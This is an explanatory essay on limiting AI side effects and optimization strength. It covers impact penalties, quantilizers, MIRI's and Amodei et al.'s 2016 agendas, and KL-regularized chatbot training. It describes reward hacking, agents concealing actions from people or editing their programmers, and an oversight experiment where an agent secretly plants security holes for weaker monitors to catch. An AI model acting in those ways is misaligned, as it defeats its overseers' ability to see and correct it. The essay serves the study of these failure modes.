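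| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after doing nothing | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Painting changes one of the four values, for a penalty of 1/4. Entering the closet changes two, for a penalty of 1/2. Turner divides the penalty by an allowance, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the score for the real task, which is to paint the square:

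$$\text{paint: } 1 - \frac{1/4}{0.5} = \frac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{closet: } 0 - \frac{1/2}{0.5} = -1$$

Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

The result depends on the list of goals. If the designers left out "square unpainted", painting would carry no penalty. Turner proved that any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal also changes its ability to achieve some other goal. But the proof covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, and no real agent can check them all. If the list is short, the affected goal may be missing from it.

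### Setting the allowance

A penalty of 1/4 is meaningful only relative to some unit. In the 2018 version of Turner's penalty, the unit is the impact of a deliberately trivial act, such as running a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The designers then allow the agent $N$ of these units. This allowance is a hard limit because the best possible task score is 1, so an action that exceeds the allowance always scores below 0, which is worse than doing nothing.

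The agent can't get around the limit by splitting an action into small steps, because the absolute changes from the steps always add up to at least the change from the whole action. It could try to enlarge the unit, for instance by making the paperclip device more disruptive. Turner prevents this by assigning a penalty of 1.01, just above the maximum task score, to any action the agent expects to enlarge the unit.

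The allowance is harder to enforce over time. Suppose pressing a button has some chance of completing the task and uses up a fifth of the allowance. The agent would never plan to press it six times, but if each new plan started with a fresh allowance, an agent whose presses kept failing could press it forever. Turner's solution is to carry past penalties over into every plan that involves doing anything, and to reset the total only at very long intervals, such as every hundred years.

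The designers still have to choose $N$. An allowance of one unit may stop the agent from doing anything useful, and a million may be enough for a disaster. Turner suggested starting low and increasing the allowance until the agent becomes useful, which works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

### Early tests

Turner tested AUP against an ordinary reward-maximizing agent on seven gridworlds, using possible arrangements of the board as auxiliary goals. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a block into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Others involved a vase, a passing dog, a person with sushi, and an obstacle that the agent should break only if a building was on fire. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put it back afterwards. The last had an off-switch that the agent could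 disable.

A version of AUP that planned ahead with access to the simulator handled these tests. In the dog test, it held back until near the end of its plan to avoid standing in the dog's path while it waited. A version that learned by trial and error had trouble with the dog and off-switch tests because it could compare an action only with waiting for a single step. Turner expected relative reachability to pass the first six tests and fail the off-switch test. He also reported the objection that success in such small worlds is like demonstrating a machine's general intelligence with noughts and crosses.

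*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner and two colleagues, extended AUP to SafeLife, a set of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, patterns of cells on a grid grow, persist or die out according to fixed rules, so one careless move can destroy a pattern far away. The paper reduced the auxiliary goals to one, generated at random. The agents still did their tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. It is surprising that a single arbitrary goal was enough, and this suggests that the list of goals matters less than the paint example implies, at least in worlds where most damage interferes with most goals.

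### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Somebody still had to guess AUP's penalty weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it from experience instead. They also replace AUP's attainable utilities with scores from any collection of *overseers*, which can be smaller AI models. Their method therefore doesn't need to work out how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is hardly possible when the agent is a language model that edits software.

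At each step $t$, the agent has several candidate actions, including a cautious baseline action $a_0$ that the designers assume to be harmless. Each overseer $q_i$ scores every candidate. The method picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

and then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action did harm. It updates the weight by

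$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, which is just what a rate of 5 per cent means.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. The average loss can exceed $\alpha$ only if the weight has risen overall. But above some threshold $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain, so it takes the baseline action, causes no loss and the weight falls again. As long as the weight starts no more than one step above the threshold, the average loss after $T$ steps is at most

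$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

With a threshold of 1, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the excess is at most 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires the overseers to notice some difference between the baseline and every other candidate. If they barely notice the harmful candidates, the threshold becomes very high and the bound is uninformative until many steps have passed.

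The main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of work. On a random half of the problems, the agent had secret instructions to insert a security hole in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

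The last column below is included for comparison and doesn't come from Overman and Bayati. It shows the average result of choosing between the quickest and the most thorough patch by flipping a coin, weighted so that the same share of security holes gets through.

| Rule | Patches with a security hole | Problems solved | Solved by the weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
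| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its targets well. But at a target of 5 per cent, it solved only about two more problems out of 300 than the coin would have. Most of the safety came from falling back on the quick patch often enough, and little came from the overseers telling good patches from bad. The overseers did better in a simpler version, where five of them each checked one thing, such as dangerous code or changes to unrelated files. At a target of 5 per cent, the method blocked 78.7 per cent of the attempts and fell back on the baseline in 66.5 per cent of all cases.

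Overman and Bayati also used two text adventure games, in which a model labelled choices such as stealing or betraying a friend as violations. In the first game, with a target of 15 per cent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the agent lost no reward. In the second, with a target of 10 per cent, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but the agent kept only 76 per cent of its reward. The abstract's phrase "preserving reward" therefore describes the first game better than the second.

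The direct comparison with AUP used a gridworld where the number of animals the agent might harm rose and fell with the seasons. The two methods had about the same rate of harm (22.5 per cent for AUP and 22.9 for the new method), but the new method, with its adjustable weight, earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. AUP's fixed weight made the agent too cautious in winter, when it once waited for 33 steps in a row.

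This is progress on choosing the weight, but the penalty is now based on an overseer's opinion of a patch, which doesn't measure how much the patch changes the world. Because of the absolute value, a patch that looks cleaner than the baseline also incurs a penalty. The guarantee applies to a long-run average. After a run of harmless actions the rule loosens, and it may keep loosening until something goes wrong. That is acceptable for bugs that engineers can find and fix, but Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

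### Consequences that people wanted

A better weight can't help if the measure ranks plans in the wrong order. In the earlier example, an agent builds a house for a homeless family. Once the house is finished, the family moves in, the children change schools and a shelter has free beds. None of this would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so a general impact measure counts all of it.

Suppose the finished house is worth 1, the building work has a penalty of 0.1, and the effects of the family living there have a penalty of 0.2. The agent scores 0.7 if it builds the house and hands over the keys, but 0.9 if it builds the house and keeps the family out. Making the agent less demanding doesn't solve the problem, since a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 would accept only keeping the family out. AUP may have the same problem, because an agent that hands over the keys can no longer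 use the house for any of its auxiliary goals.

If the designers exempted everything that follows from completing the task, they would exempt too much. Suppose the agent paints a car pink with tiny machines that copy themselves. Their spread follows from the car being pink, so it would be exempt. The designers could instead exempt only *typical* consequences. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people noticing the colour, and very few lead to spreading machines. This works for the car but fails for an agent that shuts down a nuclear power station. If a typical shutdown released a little radioactivity, the exemption would cover it, although everybody would prefer none.

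The line between a wanted consequence and a side effect seems to depend on what people value. If so, limiting impact loses much of its appeal, which was that designers wouldn't have to specify those values. An impact measure could still be useful if people listed a few permitted consequences for each task, or if it only alerted them to a plan's largest effects before the agent carried it out.

### When every action has the maximum impact

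The weather is chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow. A year after an agent moves a tin of paint, practically every molecule of air on Earth is somewhere other than where it would have been. An impact measure that adds up these displacements could give moving the tin the same score as causing a hurricane.

Say the measure has a maximum of 1 and every action reaches it, while doing nothing stays at 0. The penalty then subtracts the same $\lambda$ from every action's score and can't affect the choice between them. If $\lambda$ is larger than the most the agent can gain from its task, the agent does nothing, and if it is smaller, the agent acts as if it had no impact limit. No value of $\lambda$ makes it paint the car but refrain from causing the hurricane. Choosing less selectively among actions doesn't restore the missing information about which ones have more impact.

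This failure might also appear late. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that as a system becomes more intelligent, its model of the world may change from one in which some actions affect some things to one in which every action affects everything. The limit could therefore work throughout testing and fail when the system improves.

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by counting only effects that are predictable in advance. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which leads the voter to choose the candidate who narrowly wins. The breakfast changed the election, but nobody could have predicted in which direction, so the probability of each result is about the same with or without the AI, whereas deliberately causing a hurricane would change those probabilities.

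The objection is that an agent might then release a poison as long as it didn't know whom it would hurt. Whether it could depends on which variables the measure includes. If the poison kills 1,000 people at random in a city of a million, each resident's risk rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly register in a measure that treated each resident separately. The total number of deaths is quite predictable, though, so it would register in a measure that included the total. Relying on predictability therefore still requires choosing what to measure. AUP is less affected by chaos, because reshuffling the air leaves the agent about as able to achieve most goals as before.

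### Defining impact or learning it

If every formula needs help from human judgement, perhaps an AI should learn from people what counts as impact. Two people argue about this in LessWrong's copy of the article *Low impact*. The one defending an explicit definition is presumably Eliezer Yudkowsky, since he talks about editing the article and the page lists Yudkowsky as its creator. His critic is unnamed.

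The critic proposes an agent that avoids changing something if it predicts that a human would call the change problematic. An agent that is poor at such predictions would be unsure about many things, and could respond by leaving them alone. It would also keep the benefits of a formula. If the agent can learn what a big change is, and 1 per cent of big changes turn out to be important, it can do at least as well as a system that treats every big change as having a 1 per cent chance of being important. The critic adds that learning has a better record than definitions worked out by hand, fits existing systems more easily, and doesn't require a clean theory of impact, which probably doesn't exist.

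Yudkowsky argues in the exchange that a learned idea of impact might fail outside its training examples, just as an image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and then confidently misidentify a specially made pattern of static. A planner that searches for plans with low predicted impact would tend to find any such failures. People would have a better reason to trust the system with new kinds of plan if they understood the general rule it had learned.

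He also doubts that uncertainty would lead to manageable caution. He imagines ten human checkers who can each do four detailed and forty quick checks a day, for a total of 440. If the system flags a catastrophic action but ranks it the thousandth most worrying, nobody checks it. The critic's scheme could tell the agent to leave all unchecked items alone, but if there are thousands of them, the agent may not be able to do anything.

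The critic worries most about the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans are partly optimized to *look* low-impact. So the two agree on where a learned measure would probably fail, but disagree about whether anybody could write down a formula that would be more reliable there.

Practice has since moved towards using a critic. Overman and Bayati's overseers are models trained to assess patches, and no one had to define a suspicious change for them. But their test doesn't settle Yudkowsky's worry. The overseers had trouble recognizing security holes even though the agent wasn't searching for patches that would fool those particular overseers. The method stayed on target only because it received feedback after each choice on whether the patch had been harmful, which would come too late for the plans Yudkowsky had in mind.

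## Why the 2016 research agendas asked for both

In 2016, two groups of researchers published lists of open problems in AI safety. Both lists included limiting side effects, but only MIRI's also had an entry for limiting how hard an agent optimizes.

### Two lists of problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain, and co-authors from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley looked for problems that researchers could already study by experiment. They illustrate five such problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot should clean without knocking over a vase, which is the problem of side effects. It also shouldn't switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess, which is *reward hacking*, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The other three problems are how to supervise the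 robot when people have little time to check its work, how to let it experiment safely, and how to prepare it for places unlike the ones it trained in.

In their section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggest an impact penalty or an impact budget. They think an agent might learn the penalty from many different tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also consider penalizing *empowerment*, which measures how precisely an agent could control its surroundings. This has the same problem as counting bits in the dam example. A button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent at most one bit of empowerment. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum, even though the notes change very little. An agent with this penalty might also smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it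 later.

Amodei and colleagues discuss how hard an agent optimizes only in passing. Their section on reward hacking gives the example of a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well. The designer rewards the robot for using bleach, and the robot pours it down the drain. Among other remedies, they suggest capping the reward so that the agent gains nothing from extreme strategies with a tiny chance of a huge payoff. They point out that a cap wouldn't stop the robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Taylor's quantilizer appears only in the references, as one of several works by MIRI.

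"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't explain why it has no heading for mild optimization, but the way it sorts problems is probably part of the reason. It sorts them by whether they come from the objective, the difficulty of checking it, or the learning process. Optimizing too hard doesn't fit this scheme well, because it makes a mistake in the objective worse without being a separate mistake. There was also little to experiment on. Taylor and colleagues noted in the same year that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources and capabilities to be anything else.

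Still, how hard an agent optimizes matters to the account of side effects in *Concrete Problems*. The paper says an agent might cause major disruption to gain even a tiny advantage in its task, which is how a maximizer behaves.

Impact measures and mild optimization are two of the eight topics in MIRI's agenda, by Taylor and colleagues. The agenda's conclusion groups them with *conservative concepts*. Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and then has to make one. It might make an extremely small one, because that is cheaper to make and still counts as a screwdriver. With a conservative concept, it would make a fairly average one. Taylor and colleagues expected progress on these three topics to help people build advanced systems that "fail gracefully and admit of online testing and modification", meaning that a mistake in the goal would do limited damage and people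 could correct the system while it was running.

MIRI's announcement of the agenda more explicitly distinguishes limiting the resources a system puts into a decision from limiting how much change the system decides to cause. Limiting how strongly a system selects among options also differs from limiting that change.

The announcement gives two main reasons for working on all the topics at once. MIRI hoped that a system with several of these features would deserve much more confidence than a system with only one, and it wanted a hedge in case some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable. Each limit can serve as a hedge if it is useful by itself, but having both justifies more confidence only if one works in at least some of the cases where the other fails.

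MIRI also charted how the topics in its 2016 agenda correspond to those in *Concrete Problems* and in its 2014 agenda. Both of those have a counterpart to impact measures but none to mild optimization, so MIRI's 2016 agenda was the only one of the three that included both limits by name.

### What became of MIRI's agenda

MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on the new agenda. According to MIRI's slides for an August 2016 talk, the agenda's assumptions were that future AI systems might be substantially similar to the machine learning of the time and that very general AI might arrive soon.

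Progress was slow. Taylor officially led the work but, by her own account, mostly did other things, including logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The only concrete ideas she reported from the agenda were about getting a system to notice when its training examples leave a question open, and she came to think this work was probably a dead end. She and her colleagues understood the other topics only slightly better than before, and still vaguely.

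She thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. The group had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without any strong intuition that progress was possible. It was also unclear what would count as a solution, which made the problems hard to study by theory alone. In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues had described a similar difficulty with mild optimization. They didn't know how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because they didn't know how to measure optimization. They did suggest a practical test using video games with deliberate glitches, where a successful mild optimizer would get a high score without exploiting them.

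Taylor and her co-author Patrick LaVictoire left MIRI in 2017, according to an update reposted by the Future of Life Institute. MIRI reported in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on the agenda. It still considered the problems highly important, but less obviously tractable than its other research. Taylor and colleagues republished the agenda in 2020 as a chapter in a book on the ethics of AI.

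This history provides little evidence about whether the two limits complement each other, because the group never got far enough to test the idea. The quantilizer is older than the agenda, and Krakovna and Turner developed their impact measures separately. The agenda's argument for the combination is very short, and most of the reasoning is in the Arbital articles on mild optimization and low impact, which LessWrong now hosts.

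### Minimizing impact as hard as possible

An agent with an impact penalty is usually still a maximizer. Once it has found a good way to do its task, it can gain most by reducing the penalty further. LessWrong's entry on mild optimization describes such an agent searching weird extremes for a way to lower the twentieth decimal place of its impact. If the impact measure has even a subtle flaw, this search will tend to find it.

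LessWrong's copy of *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. After the cure, fewer people die each year than if the AI had done nothing. If the measure counts that difference as impact, the AI can lower its impact by making sure that other people die instead. If the cure saves ten million people a year, nine million other deaths would remove 90 per cent of the measured difference, but an agent that minimizes impact as hard as it can would make sure that all ten million die.

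Other flaws give the agent a reason to prevent or undo changes in the world. In the sushi example, the agent interferes with a person's meal because its baseline is the starting state. A baseline in which the agent does nothing avoids that problem, but the agent's first action still slightly disturbs everything around it, so it has a reason to push everything back to where it would have been. *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that spreads across galaxies to do this, and another that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it. An AI with several tasks ahead of it might use the first one to set up a weather-control system, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

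Machines spread across galaxies are a huge change, and a sensible impact measure would count them. The plan is attractive only if the measure gives the machines less weight than the things they hold in place. The designers might never notice this error, because nobody would think to test such a plan, but an agent that compares every available plan would find it.

An agent can also reduce its measured impact by hiding what it does. People who see that a car has turned pink will stop, stare and tell their friends. If the measure counts these reactions, the agent has a reason to keep people from seeing the car. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it during its daily tasks. According to *Low impact*, a more intelligent AI might find that it can edit people's brains so they don't notice the changes it makes.

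An impact penalty can fail because of its arithmetic. Somebody once wrote one on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator came very close to zero in some imaginable universes. Yudkowsky was alarmed but couldn't put his objection into words. Dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous penalty, so very unlikely events can dominate the agent's decisions. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a quadrillion-point penalty is an expected penalty of 1,000 points, which far outweighs a task worth one point. The agent would have put all its effort into making these remote possibilities even less likely.

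Fixing the flaws in an impact penalty one at a time may not help much. When the penalty rules out the agent's favourite plan, the next best may be a very similar plan that the definition of impact doesn't cover. A smarter agent also has more plans to choose from, including ones that its designers can't imagine. If it expects more tasks, it might influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact or to exempt more consequences from the penalty.

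A mild optimizer would stop once the measured impact was fairly low, so it would be less likely to find the flaw in the measure. How much less likely depends on how unusual a plan must be to exploit the flaw. Very few plans involve controlling the weather, so a mild optimizer would be unlikely to choose one. But it could easily choose a plan that keeps a family out of a finished house, since that only requires locking a door.

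### Easy plans with enormous consequences

An effort limit by itself has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't restrict what a plan changes. LessWrong's entry says a mild optimizer might find a solution that seems weak or takes little effort but still turns the galaxies into pink-painted cars.

The self-copying painting machines could be such a solution. If the agent already has a working design, it only has to build one machine and switch it on. An impact penalty would probably rule this out, since billions of new machines are a large change on nearly any measure. The robot that closes its eyes is a smaller example. It gets the full reward with almost no effort, which is why Amodei and colleagues thought a cap on the reward wouldn't be enough.

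For these reasons, LessWrong's entry recommends combining mild optimization, an impact penalty and a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve. It warns designers not to rely on one limit to make up for known problems in another. It advises them to make each part as safe as they can by itself, then assume it still has a flaw and design the rest of the system to be safe anyway. Ideally, the impact measure would work even without a limit on optimization.

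Taylor and colleagues reject solutions that depend on a system's inability to come up with a particular strategy, because a more capable system will come up with it. A flawed impact measure fails this standard if it is safe only because the agent is too weak to find the flaw. Quantilization doesn't depend on the agent missing the flaw. A quantilizer can find it, give the plan that exploits it the highest score, and still take that plan only rarely.

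### Four agents and five plans

The Arbital articles make this argument in words. A constructed example with fictitious numbers makes it possible to check how the limits interact. Five plans are available to an agent that has to paint a car pink:

| Plan | Base probability | Score | Measured impact | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary painting | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2 | 0 |
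| Careless spraying | 0.149 | 0.95 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-replicating painters | 0.0005 | 0.9999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Painting while secretly keeping anyone from noticing | 0.0005 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The impact measure's one flaw is that it counts people's reactions to the pink car but misses what the agent does to prevent them, such as drugging the neighbours. The secret plan therefore has a lower measured impact than ordinary painting, although it does a great deal of harm.

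**The maximizer** takes the plan with the highest score. That is the self-replicating painters at 0.9999, so the harm is 1,000,000.

**The agent with only an impact limit** subtracts 0.05 points for each unit of measured impact and takes the highest result:

| Plan | Score minus penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 − 0.05 × 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary painting | 0.90 − 0.05 × 2 | 0.80 |
| Careless spraying | 0.95 − 0.05 × 6 | 0.65 |
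| Self-replicating painters | 0.9999 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −49.0001 |
| Secret painting | 0.97 − 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.965 |

The penalty easily rules out the self-replicating painters. But the agent then takes the secret plan, which does 10,000 points of harm.

**The quantilizer without an impact limit** uses the original scores and $q = 0.4$. Starting from the top, it keeps the self-replicating painters (0.0005), the secret plan (0.0005) and careless spraying (0.149). These add up to 0.15, so it also keeps 0.25 of the 0.45 for ordinary painting. Dividing everything by 0.4 gives the chance of each plan, and the expected harm is

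$$0.00125 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.00125 \times 10{,}000 + 0.3725 \times 5 \approx 1{,}264$$

Almost all of this comes from the self-replicating painters, even though the agent takes that plan only once in 800 jobs.

**The agent with both limits** is a quantilizer that uses the scores after the penalty. The secret plan now ranks first, with base probability 0.0005, and ordinary painting makes up the other 0.3995 of the top 0.4. The agent therefore takes the secret plan with probability 0.0005 / 0.4 = 0.00125, and the expected harm is 0.00125 × 10,000 = 12.5.

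| Agent | Self-replicating painters | Secret painting | Careless spraying | Ordinary painting | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| Impact limit only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Quantilizer only | 0.125% | 0.125% | 37.25% | 62.5% | about 1,264 |
| Both | 0% | 0.125% | 0% | 99.875% | 12.5 |

Combining the quantilizer with the impact penalty does about a hundredth of the harm of the quantilizer alone, and the average score is still 0.90. The impact penalty removes the self-replicating painters, which do so much damage that even a small chance of them adds a lot of expected harm. The quantilizer makes the secret plan rare, which the impact penalty can't do because that plan scores best under the penalty.

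The result also depends on $q$. Arbital's *Other-izing* mentions that a better decision rule than maximizing or satisficing should ideally have an adjustable strength of optimization. In a quantilizer, $q$ sets that strength. At $q = 0.01$, the agent with both limits would take the secret plan 5 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of 500. At $q = 0.0005$, it would always take it, just like the agent with only an impact limit. With a larger $q$, the agent chooses the secret plan less often but can also choose worse plans from further down the list. At $q = 0.9$, the expected harm falls to about 6.4, but the agent leaves the car unpainted a third of the time.

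### With a better impact measure

Suppose the designers notice the flaw and fix it, raising the secret plan's measured impact from 0.1 to 100. The plan's score after the penalty is now 0.97 − 5 = −4.03, so the agent with only an impact limit chooses ordinary painting and does no harm.

Adding a quantilizer can't improve on that, and it can make things worse. At $q = 0.4$ it makes no difference, because ordinary painting has a base probability of 0.45, which is enough to fill the whole 0.4. At $q = 0.6$ the agent keeps the full base probability of ordinary painting and of careless spraying, plus 0.001 of doing nothing. It then sprays carelessly 0.149 / 0.6 = 24.8 per cent of the time, and the expected harm is 0.248 × 5, or about 1.24.

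The effort limit causes all of that harm, because it makes the agent accept something worse than the best plan it knows. *Other-izing* makes a similar criticism of satisficers. If an agent accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 and knows one worth 0.98, it might also accept a mixture of that policy and a worthless one, with a chance of up to about 3 per cent of following the worthless one.

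An effort limit therefore works like insurance against flaws in the impact measure. The designers don't know whether the measure is flawed, so they have to weigh a small, regular harm against a large, occasional one. Assume the only possible flaw is the one in the example and $q = 0.6$. If the measure is flawed, the quantilizer reduces the expected harm from 10,000 to about 9.6. If the measure is sound, the quantilizer raises the expected harm from 0 to 1.24. The quantilizer is then worth having if the chance of a flaw is more than about 1 in 8,000. If the secret plan did only 10 points of harm, the chance would have to be more than about 12 per cent.

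With an advanced agent, it would be hard to be 99.99 per cent certain that nobody had overlooked a flaw. This is probably the best argument for asking for both limits, but it assumes that exploiting the flaw would do far more harm than the ordinary carelessness that the effort limit allows.

### When both limits miss the same harm

The combination does well in the example because the plan whose impact the measure underestimates is rare in the base distribution. If that plan were common, the quantilizer would offer much less protection. Suppose the base probability of secret painting is 0.05, with the probability of ordinary painting reduced to compensate, and the impact measure has the same flaw as before. At $q = 0.4$, the agent with both limits takes the secret plan 12.5 per cent of the time, and the expected harm rises from 12.5 to 1,250.

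A critic could say that this is likely in practice, because two imperfect limits may have the same blind spot. Designers might leave an effect out of the impact measure because nobody notices it, and people might go on causing it for the same reason. The garage workers who pour paint down the drain would be an example if nobody tested the groundwater, because the base distribution would include the habit and the measure wouldn't record any change. So if each limit misses one harmful plan in a hundred, the two together may miss more than one in 10,000.

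The choice of effort limit matters too. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 on the penalized scores would reject every plan in the original table except the secret one. With a threshold of 0.6, it would also accept ordinary painting and careless spraying, but it would have no reason to prefer them to the secret plan. Mild optimization protects against a flaw in the impact measure only if its selection rule makes the agent unlikely to choose plans that exploit the flaw.

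A flawed impact penalty can introduce a harm that the quantilizer would have avoided. If the secret plan originally scored 0.85, a quantilizer with $q = 0.4$ would fill its quota before reaching it. After the penalty, the plan would score 0.845 and move to the top of the list, ahead of ordinary painting at 0.80. The agent would then choose the plan once in 800 jobs.

But there is a limit to how much damage this can do. The quantilizer's guarantee, that no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution, holds for any way of scoring the plans. In the original table, the average harm under the base distribution is

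$$0.149 \times 5 + 0.0005 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.0005 \times 10{,}000 \approx 506$$

Dividing by 0.4 gives about 1,264, which is the highest expected harm for any quantilizer with this base distribution and $q = 0.4$. The quantilizer without an impact limit already reaches this maximum because it keeps every harmful plan in full. Adding an impact penalty therefore couldn't increase the expected harm, however badly the designers had chosen the impact measure.

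The two limits can fail together, but designers who trust their base distribution can add an impact penalty without losing the quantilizer's guarantee. Adding a quantilizer is less safe, even if they trust their impact measure, because it may bring back the careless spraying that the penalty had ruled out.

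## Whether limiting effort also limits change

Designers who trust their base distribution might doubt that they need an impact penalty. A quantilizer picks from plans that trusted people would try, and those people rarely cause large-scale damage. If that keeps the agent's effects small, designers don't have to define impact and can avoid most of the problems with impact measures.

### When large changes are already rare

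In the best case, limiting effort also limits change. Suppose a company wants an AI to manage its archive. The base distribution comes from the behavior of the staff, who wipe the whole archive by mistake on one working day in 100,000. A quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ wipes it at most ten times as often, which is one day in 10,000.

The ceiling applies to average impact just as it does to average cost. For any impact measure $d$ that is never negative,

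$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[d] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[d]}{q}$$

The quantilizer never computes $d$, so this holds whether $d$ is relative reachability, AUP or a measure not yet invented. An impact penalty protects only against changes that its formula measures. In this respect, an effort limit with a good base distribution limits impact better than an impact penalty does.

But quantilizing only limits how often large changes happen. If the quantilizer does wipe the archive, the whole archive is lost, whereas an impact budget would have excluded the plan. Quantilizing also does little about large changes that people make routinely, such as burning the stubble on their fields every autumn.

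Most of the protection comes from the base distribution. Suppose the designers replace the staff's habits, as the base distribution, with a random choice among the fifty commands that the archive's software accepts. One of those commands erases everything. A quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ still applies 3.3 bits of selection, but its chance of erasing the archive can now be as high as 20 per cent.

### Bits as a measure of impact

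Yudkowsky's measure of optimization can also be applied to outcomes. The number of bits then measures how improbable it was, by default, that the outcome would be at least this good by the agent's own preferences. If a car had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being pink by tonight anyway, an agent that makes it pink has achieved about ten bits. A comment on *Reframing Impact*, Turner's series of posts about what impact is, proposed using these bits as the impact measure. The idea is somewhat appealing because a single number would limit both effort and change. A galaxy full of pink cars, for example, is extremely improbable unless something steers towards it, so it would count as an enormous impact.

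Bits measure how improbable an outcome is, not how much it changes the world, so flooding a valley can score fewer bits than winning a chess game. Side effects don't affect the score. All outcomes with a pink car are equally good by the agent's preferences, so painting the car scores ten bits whether the agent works carefully or burns down the garage next door. If it burns down the garage and fails to paint the car, it scores zero bits, because every default outcome would have been at least as good.

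Counting the improbability of the whole outcome, instead of the part the agent cares about, has the weather problem again, because any exact arrangement of the world's air is so improbable that doing nothing would score about as many bits as causing a hurricane. A better approach is to compare two whole probability distributions and measure how much more likely the agent makes each event than it would otherwise be. Engineers who train language models already do something like this, although they usually compare distributions over what the model does, not over what happens to the world.

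### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to imitate human text. They then train it further to earn a high reward, usually from another model that predicts which answers people will like. The reward is a proxy objective, and a model that optimizes it too hard eventually produces nonsense that the reward model overrates. To prevent this, developers penalize the chatbot for departing from the first-stage model, which serves as the reference policy:

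$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the agent ever does something the reference policy never does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

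This is an effort limit, with the reference policy as the base distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley, derives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

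That factor has no upper bound. Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer once in a thousand times, the reward model scores that answer at 10 and every other answer at 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model then gives the flattering answer 96 per cent of the time, whereas a quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ would give it at most 1 per cent of the time.

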